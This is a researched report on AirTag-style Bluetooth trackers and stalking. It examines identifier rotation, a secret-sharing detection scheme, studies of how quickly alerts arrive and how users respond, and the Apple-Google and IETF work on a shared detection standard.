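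Apple says that the second-generation AirTag, announced in January 2026, has a louder speaker that people can hear from up to twice as far away. The new tag also has a different chime, and an iPhone can guide its user to the tag from up to 50% farther away than before. In the announcement, Apple mentions no change to how long an alert takes to appear or how long the tag waits before sounding.

### Why a tracker keeps one name for a day

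Apple also says that the new tag's Bluetooth identifiers change frequently. Kumar and colleagues point out that if they didn't, a receiver near someone's house could show whether that person is home, and a large network of receivers could track much of a city's population.

But the same name changes would hide a planted tag from its target. If a tag changed its name every 15 minutes, the target's phone would record 32 different tags in an eight-hour day, each apparently nearby for only 15 minutes. The phone could still flag a tag that travelled with it for 10 minutes, but it could not check whether the same tag later followed the target home. Its alerts would therefore rest on weak evidence, and it would send more false alarms.

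The companies' solution is to make a tracker change its name less often when it is separated from its owner. In the draft by Ledvina and colleagues, a tracker changes its name every 15 minutes near its owner and every 24 hours when separated. Kumar and colleagues report that Apple, Google and Samsung all use the 24-hour interval for separated trackers. An AirTag broadcasts every two seconds, so it repeats each name 450 times near its owner and 43,200 times when separated.

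This works well if separated tags are either lost or planted, but many are neither. *Abuse-Resistant Location Tracking* (Eldridge, Beck and colleagues, 2024) points out that people often carry a separated tag because they share belongings with its owner. A woman who takes the family car may have her husband's tag on the key ring, and it will broadcast the same name all day.

Delano and colleagues add that if a tag changes its name slowly, a stalker could follow a target through the target's own tag. They also mention activists and migrants who may face government surveillance, some of whom are also abuse survivors. The same person may therefore need her own tag to change its name often, but the tag her former partner has hidden in her bag to change its name rarely.

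### Splitting the identifier into shares

Eldridge and colleagues designed a tag that reduces this conflict. It changes its broadcast name every few seconds but keeps a hidden identifier for 24 hours. Each broadcast carries one share of the hidden identifier, and only a phone that collects enough shares can recover it. A target's phone can collect enough because a planted tag stays nearby for a long time, whereas a stranger's receiver usually picks up a passing tag for only a few minutes.

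The method is called secret sharing, and a straight line can illustrate it. Suppose the hidden identifier is 7. The tag picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and each broadcast contains one point on that line. Someone who receives only the point (1, 10) learns nothing about the identifier, because lines through that point can cross the vertical axis at any height. If they also receive (2, 13), they can draw the line and see that it crosses the axis at 7.

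Two points are enough for a straight line, but a designer can raise the threshold by using a more complicated curve. A polynomial of degree *t* takes *t* + 1 points to pin down, and any *t* points reveal nothing about the secret. (The real scheme does this arithmetic with a finite set of numbers, which makes the "nothing" exact.)

A phone in a busy place also receives points from other people's tags. The tags cannot label their points, because a label would let strangers link the broadcasts. Suppose the phone receives six points: (1, 10), (2, 13), (3, 5), (4, 19), (5, 22) and (6, 11). Any two of them define a line, so two points are no longer enough to find the right line. But only one line passes through more than two of the points. It passes through four and meets the vertical axis at 7. The other two points, (3, 5) and (6, 11), must have come from other tags.

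Error correction does this on a larger scale. Engineers developed error-correcting codes to recover messages that arrive partly garbled, and Eldridge and colleagues treat the other tags' shares as the garbled parts. The phone needs more shares than the polynomial alone would require, because it has to distinguish the tracker's shares from those of other tags.

In the scheme's recommended version, a tag sends a new share every four seconds, or 900 an hour. A phone needs 825 shares to recover the tag's identifier, so to do this within an hour it must pick up about 92% of the broadcasts. It can then use the identifier to contact the tag and help the phone's user find it. Anyone who picks up no more than 591 shares, or about 39 minutes' worth, cannot tell that they came from the same tag. Between those two figures, the scheme guarantees neither privacy nor detection. Phones in the finding network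 do not pass the shares on, because a company that collected them centrally could recover the identifiers of ordinary owners' tags.

The 39 minutes are a total for each 24-hour period. A receiver in an office lobby would rarely get that much, but one beside the owner's desk would. A network of receivers that pooled their shares could too. The scheme may also miss a tag in a car that makes only short trips, because the researchers designed it to detect a tag after an hour of continuous contact.

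The recommended version can also handle only three hidden tags at once. If a stalker plants four, the phone may detect none of them. Eldridge and colleagues note that a four-pack of AirTags costs about as much as a GPS tracker. Designing for six tags would solve this problem but shorten the private period from 39 minutes to 22.

Researchers disagree about whether the scheme is ready to use. Delano and colleagues cite it as a solution that may protect owners without weakening detection. Kumar and colleagues agree that it achieves both aims, and found it to be the only system they reviewed that does. But they judge it impractical because the extra data does not fit into one Bluetooth message, so the tag has to broadcast twice as often, which halves its battery life. Newer versions of Bluetooth allow longer messages and might ease the problem. Until then, the obstacle is mostly commercial, since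 owners would have to change the battery about twice a year for a protection most of them would never notice.

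## How well do the tracking alerts work?

A tracking alert helps a target only if it arrives, it arrives early enough to matter, the target understands it, and the target then finds the tracker and deals with it safely. Even small failure rates at these four steps add up. If 90% of the people who reached each step got through it, only about 66% would get through all four (0.9⁴).

The best evidence on these steps comes from two experiments in *AirTag-Facilitated Stalking Protection* (Gerhardt, Fassl and colleagues, 2025). In the first, 50 people knowingly carried an AirTag to test whether their phones would warn them. In the second, 19 people carried one unknowingly so the researchers could see how they reacted to an unexpected warning.

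### Whether the alert arrives

The 50 participants in the first experiment worked at the researchers' institute, a German centre for information security. Half had iPhones and half had Android phones. Each participant took an AirTag home and kept it close for two days, or until an alert appeared. Gerhardt and Fassl report that all 25 iPhones gave an alert, but only 14 of the 25 Android phones did.

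With so few phones, the percentages are rough. Fourteen out of 25 is 56%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 76%. The interval for the iPhones is about 86% to 100%. If iPhone alerts failed one time in ten, about 7% of such experiments would still produce a perfect score. The gap between the two systems is unlikely to be due to chance, because if they were equally reliable, a difference this large would occur less than once in a thousand experiments.

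The researchers could not explain the Android failures, because Google's detection software is proprietary. The failures were not linked to the phone's age or its version of Android. Google's software has to run on phones from many manufacturers, which is probably harder than running on iPhones alone. Limiting scans to save battery may also contribute. When Heinrich and colleagues carried a tag in a coat pocket, the iPhone recorded it at 35 places, while AirGuard, which Android limits to occasional scans, recorded it at seven. But Android may not place the same limits on Google's own detector.

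The software versions on the phones date the experiment to around the end of 2023. Google had started to warn Android users about AirTags in August 2023, so they already had an automatic warning besides the AirTag's sound before the joint launch with Apple in May 2024. The experiment therefore tested a detector that was only a few months old, and Google may have improved it since. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test on the phones of 2026 or with the second-generation AirTag. Six Colors (2026) listed the new tag's features in February but didn't report how often the alerts arrive.

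Coverage was worse before Google added its alerts. *Stop Following Me!* (Turk and Hutchings, 2024) describes a test in February 2023 in which three people carried five brands of tracker through an ordinary day. The iPhone found the AirTag but missed a Chipolo tag that used the same Apple network. A Google Pixel phone running AirGuard found the AirTag and a Tile within 25 minutes. A Samsung Galaxy phone, also running AirGuard, found nothing, even after its owner ran more than ten miles with all five trackers in a pocket. Samsung's app missed Samsung's own tracker on all three phones. Testing one phone of each kind on one day can't establish a failure rate, but it shows that having the right app installed did not guarantee detection.

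Today's built-in alerts cover trackers on both Apple's and Google's finding networks, which removes much of that patchwork. Tile was still an exception in October 2025. According to *Security and Privacy Analysis of Tile's Location Tracking Protocol* (2025), a target had to install Tile's app, find the scan in a submenu and stay on that screen for about ten minutes, because leaving it stopped the scan. Someone with no reason to suspect a Tile is unlikely to do any of this.

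### How long it takes

*Will our Colleagues Detect the AirTag?*, a 2024 poster by Gerhardt, Fassl and Krombholz, gives the same counts for the first experiment and also reports how long the alerts took. The iPhone alerts took between one and 24 hours, with a median of four hours and a mean of just under five. The Android alerts had a median of four and a half hours but a mean of almost 12.

The Android median makes the alerts look better than they were. The mean is so far above the median that some waits must have been very long, with the slower seven of the 14 alerts averaging more than 19 hours. The median also leaves out the 11 people who never got an alert. If it included them, it would equal the wait for the second-slowest alert.

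Most alerts on both systems came after the participant got home, so the delay depends heavily on how someone spends the day. This helps explain why earlier researchers got such different results.

Around the end of 2022, Shafqat and colleagues drove and walked around a city with three iPhones and four AirTags, starting at different times of day and avoiding home and anywhere else their iPhones might recognize. The three phone models gave their alerts within minutes of each other. The alerts came after about eight hours on trips that started at 9 am or 1 pm, a little over four hours on one that started at 7 pm, two hours on one that started at 9 pm, and about half an hour on one that started at 11 pm.

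Judging by these times, an iPhone away from familiar places seems to have held the alert for eight hours or until shortly after 11 pm, whichever came first, with a minimum wait of about 30 minutes. Shafqat and colleagues suggest that Apple speeds up the alerts at night because stalking is more dangerous then and fewer strangers' tags are around to cause false alarms. They also found that when they turned off Significant Locations, the iPhone feature that learns where its user often goes, the phone gave no alert even when its user got home.

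| Test | Conditions | Time until the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Heinrich and colleagues, iOS 15.2 | Tag in a coat pocket, until the user got home | 1 h 45 min |
| | Tag in a backpack, six hours away from home | 4 h 14 min |
| | Tag in a car's fuel cap, two half-hour drives | No alert |
| Shafqat and colleagues, iOS 16.1.2 | Away from familiar places, starting at 1 pm | About 8 h |
| | Away from familiar places, starting at 11 pm | About 30 min |
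| Turk and Hutchings, iPhone, February 2023 | Ordinary day; alert came shortly after reaching home | 5 h 41 min |
| Gerhardt and colleagues, 25 iPhones | Ordinary days | Median 4 h |
| Gerhardt and colleagues, 25 Android phones | Ordinary days | Median 4 h 30 min for 14 phones; no alert on 11 |

An alert that arrives after four hours is usually too late to keep a new address secret, but an alert on the first evening could still cut short months of tracking by a former partner who already knows where the target lives. A study that reports only the average delay doesn't separate these two cases.

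Shafqat and colleagues also tested for false alarms by taking iPhones onto a bus with an AirTag that was separated from its owner. The phones within four metres of the tag gave an alert after just over 30 minutes. If Apple used its night-time rule all day, many commuters would presumably get false alerts. Aanjhan Ranganathan, one of the researchers, called unwanted tracking an "extremely hard problem to solve without annoying the users" in Northeastern University's *Apple AirTags can track lost suitcase, but slow to alert for stalking*.

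### What people make of the warning

The 19 people in the second experiment thought they were in a study of activity tracking, but the device they carried was an AirTag in a disguised case. Most got an alert within 24 hours, and the researchers interviewed them soon afterwards.

Many participants had disregarded the alert. It was titled "AirTag Found Moving With You", and the text below said that the owner could look up the tag's location. It did not mention stalking or say that someone may have hidden the tag on purpose. A person who has never heard of an AirTag has to work out what it is, then that it is nearby, and then that a stranger or a former partner may be watching its location on a map. Some participants did not make all of these connections. Others thought the alert was no more urgent than their other notifications.

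In slides for their conference talk, Gerhardt and colleagues sort the reactions into investigating, asking someone for help, and doing nothing. Investigating did not always help. One participant thought of switching off Bluetooth and the internet, and another mentioned turning off the phone. Neither step would stop the tracker, and without Bluetooth the phone could no longer detect the tag or make it play a sound. Participants who understood the technology or already knew about this kind of abuse chose better responses, such as playing the sound and looking for the tag.

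The experiment may exaggerate how often people ignore a real alert. The participants had just accepted an electronic device from researchers, so they had an innocent explanation for anything odd on their phones. Someone who has recently left a violent partner would probably take the same message more seriously. But many targets don't suspect that they're being tracked, and they most need a clear explanation in the alert. Gerhardt and Fassl suspect that companies avoid naming the threat because they don't want people to associate their products with stalking.

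False alarms also lead people to ignore warnings. *Please Unstalk Me* (Heinrich, Würsching and Hollick, 2024) analysed two weeks of data from 14,739 AirGuard users in November 2023. The app sent 19,584 alerts to 1,986 of them, or about ten each. Users tapped on only 799 alerts, roughly 4%.

Tile trackers caused almost three-quarters of the alerts. A Tile broadcasts in the same way whether or not its owner is nearby, and it never changes its Bluetooth address, so AirGuard can mistake the Tile on a colleague's key ring for a stalker's. The researchers think that people who often spend time around a Tile get used to the alerts and stop reacting. The 4% therefore shows how rarely people look once most alerts are false, and we can't infer from it how they would respond to an alert about a tag that a stalker had planted.

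By then, AirGuard's developers had made the app more cautious about sending alerts. By default, it required a tracker to be with the user at three separate locations and for at least an hour, twice the minimum time in the 2022 version. Users who feel at risk can choose a setting that requires only two locations and 30 minutes, which is close to the optional aggressive scan that Shafqat and colleagues proposed. The app can now also detect trackers on Google's network and, according to ATHENE's *AirGuard extends protection with Google tracker* (2025), has reached 1.5 million downloads.

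Turk and Hutchings studied people who knew that someone might track them. They worked with the Assassins' Guild, a Cambridge student society whose members hunt one another with mock weapons. In late 2022, 91 players agreed that other players could track them, and 40 of them received a tracker. Players earned extra points for using a tracker.

Nineteen players answered the survey at the end. Ten had not looked for trackers. Others had checked their bags, coat pockets and bicycle seats by hand. Only one had used detection apps, and that player found nothing. Four others knew of at least one detection tool but had not used it.

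Turk and Hutchings see this as the best case for detection tools, because the players were technically confident and had a reason to protect themselves. But planting a tracker on a wary stranger in public turned out to be difficult. Only four plantings succeeded in eight weeks, and some players said they had stopped worrying as a result. The game therefore provides little evidence of how well the tools detect trackers. It is better evidence that few people will start a scan without a prompt, which counts against Tile's approach and in favour of automatic alerts.

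### Finding the tracker

After the interviews, the researchers asked the participants to use an iPhone and Apple's Find My app to find an AirTag hidden in the boot of a car. Unlike most real targets, the participants knew there was a tag to find.

Many participants still had trouble finding the tag. The "Play Sound" button did not make clear where the sound would come from, and some people could not tell whether they were hearing the phone or the tag. Many struggled to hear the faint chirp. The display showing the tag's direction and distance worked well for those who found that feature, but it confused people when the connection dropped or when the arrow disappeared and left only an approximate distance. Several participants said the search would have been much harder with poor hearing or eyesight.

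Measurements by Turk and Hutchings help explain why the sound alerts can be hard to hear. In a room with 34 decibels of background noise, a first-generation AirTag reached 86 decibels in the open and 76 in a coat pocket. Inside a bag, it reached only 40 decibels from ten centimetres away and 36.5 from five metres, barely above the background. Samsung's tracker reached 68 decibels in the bag from ten centimetres, so a small tracker can be much louder inside a bag than Apple's was.

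The second-generation AirTag should be easier to find, but perhaps not easy enough. Apple says its chirp is 50 percent louder. If that means how loud it seems to a listener, the increase is about 6 decibels, while the bag reduced the volume by 46. Longer-range directions may help more, at least for people whose phones support them.

### Why removing it can be dangerous

A target can still be in danger after finding the tracker. An abuser who sees in the app that the tag's location has stopped updating, or that the tag has spent a day in a police station, may guess that the target has found it. The target may not be ready for the abuser to know, and abuse can escalate when a target is trying to leave. An abuser who can no longer use the tag may look for another way to watch the target, or may go to the target's home.

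An abuser who sees the alert on the target's phone may learn even sooner that the target knows about the tag. If the target plays the sound to find the tag, anyone in earshot could realize they are searching for it.

Some survivors have therefore chosen not to disable the tracker. Heinrich, Würsching and Hollick describe an interview study in which several people left a working AirTag in a known place so that the abuser would believe they were still carrying it. Gerhardt and Fassl suggest that a target could "forget" the tag somewhere other than home. This can give the target time, but only if the place fits their usual routine, because a tag that sits in a library all night will soon look suspicious.

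These choices complicate an otherwise good proposal from Gerhardt and colleagues, that phones guide people step by step through identifying and disabling a tracker. Removing the battery is a sensible last step for someone who has picked up a stranger's tag, but someone who lives with the owner could be wrong to start there. The guide should ask about safety before it explains how to remove the battery, and should suggest recording the tag's serial number for the police. None of these studies followed real targets to see what happened after they removed a tracker.

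### Why real targets would usually do worse

Gerhardt and colleagues checked every participant's phone before the first experiment. Without this check, many participants would have missed the alert because they had turned off Bluetooth or location services, often used airplane mode, had opted out of the Find My network or had silenced notifications they thought unnecessary. Most had done so for unrelated reasons and did not know these choices affected tracking alerts. The participants worked at a security research institute, so other users are unlikely to know more.

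The researchers also used only phones that supported the alerts, and asked people to keep the AirTag with them. But between December 2022 and November 2023, when AirGuard users reported where they had found a tracker, it was in a car in 70% of cases. In tests by Heinrich and colleagues, a car was the only hiding place for which the iPhone never showed an alert. The perfect score for iPhones therefore applies to a tag in a bag or a coat, and may not hold for one in a car, the most common hiding place.

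Also, no participant in the experiments lived with an abuser who knew their passcode, could switch off the alerts or could bring the tag back within range of its owner's phone every night. On average, survivors who live with their abuser probably get fewer alerts than the participants did and have less freedom to act on them.

People who fear a particular person may notice an alert sooner, and a support worker may help them search for the tracker. But these advantages make up only for weaknesses in the steps after an alert, so they can't help someone whose phone never produced one.

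### Whether stalking has fallen

The researchers disagree about how much the safeguards help. Turk and Hutchings call them "little more than security theatre". Gerhardt and Fassl write that the safeguards fail to protect everyone but "help reduce harm in many instances". The second view seems more plausible, since police records include women who found a tag because of an alert. But both teams tested whether a feature works rather than measuring harm, and a feature can work without reducing the number of people stalkers track.

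A stalker may switch to a GPS device that triggers no alert, or may learn the target's address before the alert arrives. But alerts might also deter some people from planting tags, which would prevent stalking without an alert appearing on a target's phone. Tests of whether alerts arrive would not measure this effect.

AirGuard's records come closest to a continuous measure of stalking, but they only count alerts. In the winter of 2021–22, the app steadily rated about 0.2% of the users who shared data as high risk, meaning that a tracker had followed them for more than 24 hours. Some of those trackers may have belonged to relatives, and some users may have been testing the app. Two years later, the app sent 19,584 alerts in two weeks, and users reported finding 12 trackers in that time. Reporting was voluntary and possible only on Android, so stalkers may have planted many more.

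A study of whether alerts reduce stalking would need to find trackers without relying on the alerts, since better alerts also produce more reports. Researchers could recruit people through domestic violence services and, with their consent, search every participant's car and belongings, whether or not a phone had given a warning. They would also have to look for GPS devices and for tracking software on phones, or they would count a stalker who switched methods as a success. They would need to record how long each tracker had been in place and whether threats or violence followed its discovery.

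Such a study also needs a comparison group. Switching off the alerts for half of the participants would be unethical, but companies often release software updates in stages. If Apple or Google improved its alerts and chose at random which phones got the update first, researchers could compare the two groups during the weeks before the other phones got it, and nobody would lose protection they already had. A few weeks might be enough to show whether targets find trackers sooner, but probably not whether stalkers plant fewer of them.

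The study would have to be large, even among people at high risk. Suppose stalkers are tracking 1 in 100 of them, and better alerts would cut that to 1 in 200. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 4,700 people in each group. If the rate were 1 in 100,000, as in the earlier example of the general public, and better alerts also halved it, they would need about 4.7 million in each group.

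No single organization has all the necessary data. Apple and Google control the updates and could count alerts on the phones of users who agree. Apple also has customer complaints and police requests to identify a tag's owner. Police forces know which cases led to charges. Domestic violence services know what happened to their clients, including many who never went to the police. National statistics offices could ask in their stalking surveys whether a tracker was involved and how the victim found it. Combining these records would create a list of people hiding from someone, so domestic violence services would have good reason to refuse to share theirs unless researchers could keep names and addresses out of it.

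## How did Apple and Google come to share a detection standard?

In May 2023 Apple and Google announced a common way for phones to recognize trackers, and a year later both companies' phones were using it. Until then, a target's protection depended on which phone they owned and which tracker the stalker had bought. An iPhone warned its user about an AirTag. An Android phone could pick up the same signal, but at first had no software to act on it.

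### A tracker from one company, a phone from another

Each tracker company had its own broadcast format, command for making a tag chirp and records of who owned which tag. A phone that recognized one company's tags could easily miss another's. According to the charter of the DULT working group, which Danyliw (2024) circulated in *WG Action*, users had to know about the danger, install several companies' apps and keep checking them to protect themselves.

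Apple released its first detection app for Android, Tracker Detect, in December 2021, but it looked for tags only when the user started a scan. Few people will do that. In the Cambridge game, only one of the 19 players who answered the survey had used a detection app. At that rate, about 50 of 1,000 targets would scan, and even a perfect app could help only those 50. Automatic alerts that worked as often as they did on Android phones in the German experiment would reach about 560 of the 1,000. Neither rate comes from real targets, but the gap is wide enough that even an unreliable automatic alert probably helps far more people than a good manual scanner.

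Manual scans are still useful to someone who already suspects a tracker. A person about to drive to a refuge needs to check the car before leaving, and an automatic alert may take hours. Delano and colleagues listed manual scanning first among their priorities for the working group, ahead of automatic detection.

Google could improve on Tracker Detect without Apple's help. AirGuard's developers had already shown that outsiders could detect AirTags with Android phones, and Google added its own warnings in August 2023. But Google could not add alerts to iPhones or make other companies' tags chirp reliably. It also could not look up the owners of those tags, because only the company that makes a tracker has those records. A phone also needs information from the tracker's maker to recognize its user's own tags. Without that information, it would warn people about the tags on their own keys.

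### From the announcement to working alerts

Apple and Google made their joint announcement and submitted a draft specification to the IETF on 2 May 2023, two years and two days after the first AirTags went on sale. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, which does not have the status of a standard and lapses after six months unless its authors renew it. Samsung, Tile, Chipolo, eufy Security and Pebblebee, which all sell trackers, expressed support. This committed them to very little, since the announcement, as iClarified reproduced it, offered instructions for manufacturers "should they choose to build these capabilities into their products".

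The companies took comments until August, according to AppleInsider's *Apple Google close to rolling out final Bluetooth tracker misuse standard*, and published a revised draft on 20 December. They had promised "a production implementation of the specification" by the end of 2023, which future versions of iOS and Android would then support.

By late January 2024 the phones still did not support the standard, and Warren Merrill complained on the IETF mailing list that businesses were losing interest. He knew of at least one manufacturer preparing to refund orders taken in mid-2023. He blamed Apple for refusing to act until the text was final, and said Google was keeping a pledge to wait for Apple.

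Brent Ledvina, the Apple engineer who is the draft's first author, replied to him in *Unwanted-trackers Digest, Vol 9, Issue 16* (Ledvina, 2024) that the December draft had met the deadline and that the companies had given no date for the phones. He was right about the phones, but calling a revised document a "production implementation" is a stretch, because most people who read the announcement would have expected working software.

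But the wait probably protected some people. The delayed products were probably meant for the finding network that Google was preparing. If so, selling them early would have given stalkers a new kind of tracker that iPhones could not detect.

The IETF's leadership approved and announced the DULT working group on 29 February 2024. One of its two chairs was Erica Olsen of the National Network to End Domestic Violence, who had warned about AirTags before they went on sale. The IETF (2025) minutes of a meeting that June list Corbin Streett, who had raised the alarm alongside her, as attending for Apple. Delano and colleagues thank Streett and Eva Galperin for contributing text to the threat model. So three of the people who criticized the AirTag's design in 2021 have helped shape the rules for trackers, though only after AirTags had been on sale for years.

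Apple and Google launched the joint alerts on iPhones and Android phones in May 2024, when the working group was less than three months old and had published nothing. They had built the alerts from their own December draft, as Ledvina and colleagues had told the group in March. Today's alerts are therefore based on an agreement between two companies, and the IETF has yet to issue a standard.

### What a tracker has to do

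The latest version of that agreement, which Ledvina and colleagues published on 25 June 2026, applies to trackers that are small and hard to spot. For anything longer than 30 cm, larger than 18 by 13 cm or bulkier than 250 cubic centimetres, it only recommends the same measures. When a phone meets an unknown tracker that complies, the two should work together as follows:

1. The tracker broadcasts at least once every four seconds. Every maker's broadcast contains the same two-byte code, which lets a phone tell trackers apart from headphones and televisions. Another byte identifies the finding network, and a single bit shows whether the tracker is near its owner.
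2. If the phone decides that the tracker is following its user, it asks the network company's server for the product's name, picture and instructions, and shows an alert.
3. The target can use the phone to make the tracker play a sound for between 5 and 30 seconds.
4. Once the target finds the tracker, they can read its identifier by tapping it with a phone or, on some models, by pressing a button and then using Bluetooth. The network company's web page then shows part of the owner's phone number or email address.
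5. The target can disable the tracker with a physical action, such as removing the battery. The maker has to supply instructions in words and pictures.

The tracker encrypts its identifier before sending it, and only the network company can decrypt it. Otherwise any stranger passing by with a phone could request the serial number and use it to follow the tracker, however often its broadcast name changed. The button also guards against strangers, because Bluetooth works from across a room and pressing the button shows that the person asking has the tracker in hand.

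An example in the draft shows why instructions need to be clear. On the AirCard, a card-shaped tracker made by Rolling Square, six quick presses of a button bring up the identifier, and five stop the card from sharing its location. A frightened person who miscounts could disable a tracker they only meant to identify, and the owner might notice that the location updates had stopped.

Every tracker must have a speaker. A motion sensor, which lets a separated tracker chirp when someone moves it, is recommended but not required. A tracker without a motion sensor must make a sound periodically instead.

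Partly hiding the owner's details is a compromise between the target's need to identify a stalker and the privacy of an owner who has lost a bag. Ledvina and colleagues allow the last four digits of a phone number to be shown, reasoning that targets often know the person tracking them and may recognize part of the number. Delano and colleagues would show no more than two digits. If final digits are evenly spread, a stranger's number has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching a suspect's last four digits and a 1 in 100 chance of matching the last two. Two digits would probably be enough for a target who suspects one former partner, but they would be weaker evidence.

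The network company should keep the owner's full details for at least 25 days after the owner unpairs the tracker, and then delete them. If the stalker unpairs the tracker as soon as the target becomes suspicious, the target has less than four weeks to find it, go to the police and have an officer request the records.

### What phones have to do

Apple and Google require much less of their own phones. A phone should not warn its user about the user's own trackers, and it has to recognize those trackers without an internet connection. It must also delete the data it uses for this when the user unpairs a tracker. But the companies set no minimum for how often the phone must scan and no limit on how long a tracker may follow someone before the phone gives a warning, so a phone that waited a week could still comply.

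Leaving the detection rule out of the standard lets each company improve its rule without asking anyone, and stalkers cannot study a secret rule to learn how to avoid it. But outsiders then have no published requirement to hold the companies to, so they could not cite one when 11 of 25 Android phones failed to give an alert in the German experiment.

The specification also lets the network company's server include, in its reply to the phone, a yes-or-no answer on whether the phone should show the alert. This might be useful for a product that keeps causing false alarms. But Ledvina and colleagues give only one example, in which the answer is yes, and set no conditions on when a company may answer no, so on paper it could silence alerts about its own trackers.

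### Whom the threat model has in mind

The working group's charter requires it to analyze the threats before publishing a protocol. Maggie Delano of Swarthmore College, Jessie Lowell of the National Network to End Domestic Violence and Shailesh Prabhu of Nokia are writing the analysis. They classify attackers by technical skill, closeness to the target and resources, such as money or a job that gives access to personal data. They classify targets by skill, resources, whether they expect to be tracked and whether they can safely use detection tools. Combining the levels they define for each trait gives 12 kinds of attacker and 24 kinds of target, or 288 possible pairs.

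Their scenarios show that a working alert may achieve little. In one, a person living with a jealous partner gets an alert and suspects that the tag is in the car, but cannot find it. The partner controls the household's money, so the target cannot take the car to a mechanic in secret. In another, the target's partner works for a technology company and inspects the target's phone, so installing a scanning app or receiving an alert would be dangerous. Delano and colleagues suggest letting such a person see a record of recent alerts by logging in on a different device.

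In a third scenario, a student finds a tag in their backpack and believes a classmate who claims to have dropped it. A second tag stays hidden in the student's car, so the student is still being tracked even though the phone, the tag and the alert all worked.

Delano and colleagues also rate 14 threats to the system. They consider one, planting several tags at once, fully solvable by making phones look for more than one tag, and they list partial remedies for 12 others. The remaining threat, for which their table gives no remedy, is a stalker who picks or mixes brands to exploit the differences between companies' safeguards. A shared standard is mainly meant to close that gap.

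The threat model covers all targets, including people without a smartphone, but it leaves out phone-monitoring apps that work without a tracker, internet-connected cars, household devices that are easy to notice, and cloud and social media accounts. An abusive partner can follow someone through several of these, so the absence of a tracker alert doesn't mean that nobody is watching. The charter also keeps the group from setting rules for how tracker companies deal with the police.

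### Where the standard stands

The working group planned to submit its protocol for publication by July 2025, along with a description of how existing trackers work, but it missed both deadlines. In March 2026, IETF's *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers (dult) Internet Drafts* still listed both submissions as milestones. A month later, IETF's *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers (dult)* showed that two of the group's three drafts had expired. These were the *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers Accessory Protocol* (Ledvina, Lazarov and colleagues, 2024), which sets out what trackers must do, and *Finding Tracking Tags* (Fossaceca and Rescorla, 2025), which covers how phones should detect them.

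| Document | Written for | Latest version | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple and Google's specification | The two companies | 25 June 2026 | Draft, expires 27 December 2026 |
| Threat model | Working group | August 2026 | Draft, expires 7 February 2027 |
| Accessory protocol | Working group | 3 November 2024 | Expired |
| Finding Tracking Tags | Working group | 6 June 2025 | Expired |

The August 2026 threat model still refers to these versions of the two expired drafts, so the group had probably not replaced them by then. The threat model also needs more work, because its definitions require easily discoverable trackers to follow the protocol, while its scope section makes this optional for them and focuses on trackers that are hard to discover. In October 2025, a reviewer rated an earlier version "On the Right Track" (Leiba, in *draft-ietf-dult-threat-model-02 early Artart review*).

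According to the October minutes in IETF's *DULT Interim* (2025), each document still needs a final call for comments within the group, a review by the IETF official who oversees it and another call across the whole IETF. The group may hold the threat model at the first stage until the other documents are ready. The minutes also record that few people were commenting, which made it hard to tell whether the members agreed.

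Three of the four people who wrote the group's expired accessory protocol also write Apple and Google's specification, which they have revised three times since May 2025. The specification is still changing, and people outside the two companies have less say over it than they had over the group's protocol.

The loss of the finding draft matters more for people targeted by stalkers. An early IETF charter for the group excluded standardizing a complete detection system for phones. The final charter went further and called for a baseline rule for deciding when someone is being tracked. That rule would give outsiders a minimum standard for testing Apple's and Google's phones, but the group has not produced it yet.

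### Objections that remain open

The day after the companies published their December 2023 draft, one commenter objected that it let manufacturers avoid printing an identifier on the tracker. The commenter argued that police and prosecutors rely on these identifiers as physical evidence, and that the IETF working group should consult victims' advocates. The group discussed the issue in March 2025, according to slides in IETF's *DULT WG Accessory Protocol (Document #3)* (2025). The companies' June 2026 version still allows a "privacy-preserving solution" in place of a serial number, and requires manufacturers to print a serial number only if the tracker has one.

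The group has also argued over whether a target should be able to disable a tracker by phone without finding it. At the June 2025 meeting, members considered a target who keeps getting alerts about a well-hidden tag, perhaps one with its speaker removed. They weighed this against the risk that a taxi driver could disable the tag on a bag a passenger left behind, or that a thief could disable the tag on a stolen bicycle.

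Some members wanted to put people before property. Others doubted that any condition on the command would work, because a tag cannot verify that the person sending the command has searched for the tag first. In October someone proposed that a phone should have to be near the tag for a long time before the phone could disable it. Someone replied that the tag has no information about how long a phone has been nearby. In August 2026, Delano and colleagues were still asking the group to consider whether the idea is feasible.

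### Why two rivals cooperated

In May 2023, Ron Huang, an Apple vice president, called the specification "a critical step forward to help combat unwanted tracking". He may well have been sincere, but the companies also had other reasons to cooperate.

It helped that only two companies had to agree. Apple and Google control the operating systems on nearly all smartphones, so one agreement between them could protect almost every smartphone user. If twenty companies had shared the market, any of them could have refused to join, and stalkers would have had reason to choose trackers that went undetected as a result.

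Each company also needed the other's phones to make its own product safer, which made an exchange attractive to both. When a stalker hid an AirTag on an Android user and the phone didn't alert the victim, Apple's reputation suffered, and by 2023 Apple was facing the Hughes lawsuit. Google was about to face the same problem in reverse, with stalkers using trackers on its new network to follow iPhone users.

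The agreement also required little change, especially from Apple. Huang said it built on the AirTag's protections, and it uses the same random wait of 8 to 24 hours before a separated tag chirps that Apple had adopted in 2021. Other manufacturers had to match features that Apple already sold. Both companies could keep their finding networks separate, because the shared part of the broadcast takes up only 12 of the 37 bytes and leaves most of the rest for each company's own data. The document history of the version by Ledvina and colleagues lists eight statements that Apple filed in 2023 about its intellectual property related to the draft.

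Most of these conditions already existed in 2021, when Apple could have approached Google before releasing the AirTag. The differences by 2023 were the lawsuit, the press coverage and Google's own plans. This suggests shared blame mattered more than the small number of firms, though neither company has said so.

### Who the agreement does not reach

Apple and Google have the most influence over manufacturers that depend on their finding networks. A company such as Chipolo, which has sold a tag for Apple's network, must accept Apple's conditions or lose access to the phones that make its product useful. The charter would build on this influence by barring rule-breaking trackers from the networks. However, at the June 2025 meeting, members heard about a device that someone could register on a network but that set off no alerts, and AirGuard did not detect it either.

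Samsung runs its own finding network and also sells Android phones, so its customers include both people who use trackers and people who may be tracked by them. It supported the specification from the start, and the June 2026 version lists it as a network provider alongside Apple, Google and Amazon. But that version includes product information server addresses only for Apple and Google, so Samsung's listing doesn't show that an iPhone can display a full alert about a Samsung tag.

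Tile also expressed support in 2023, but it does not appear on the list three years later. It has its own network too, so Apple and Google cannot deny its tags access to one. Tile also has a business reason not to adopt the standard, because if stalking targets can detect a tracker, thieves can too. After an early IETF meeting, the EFF, Galperin's organization, pointed out that Tile promoted its trackers for catching thieves, while Apple was careful not to.

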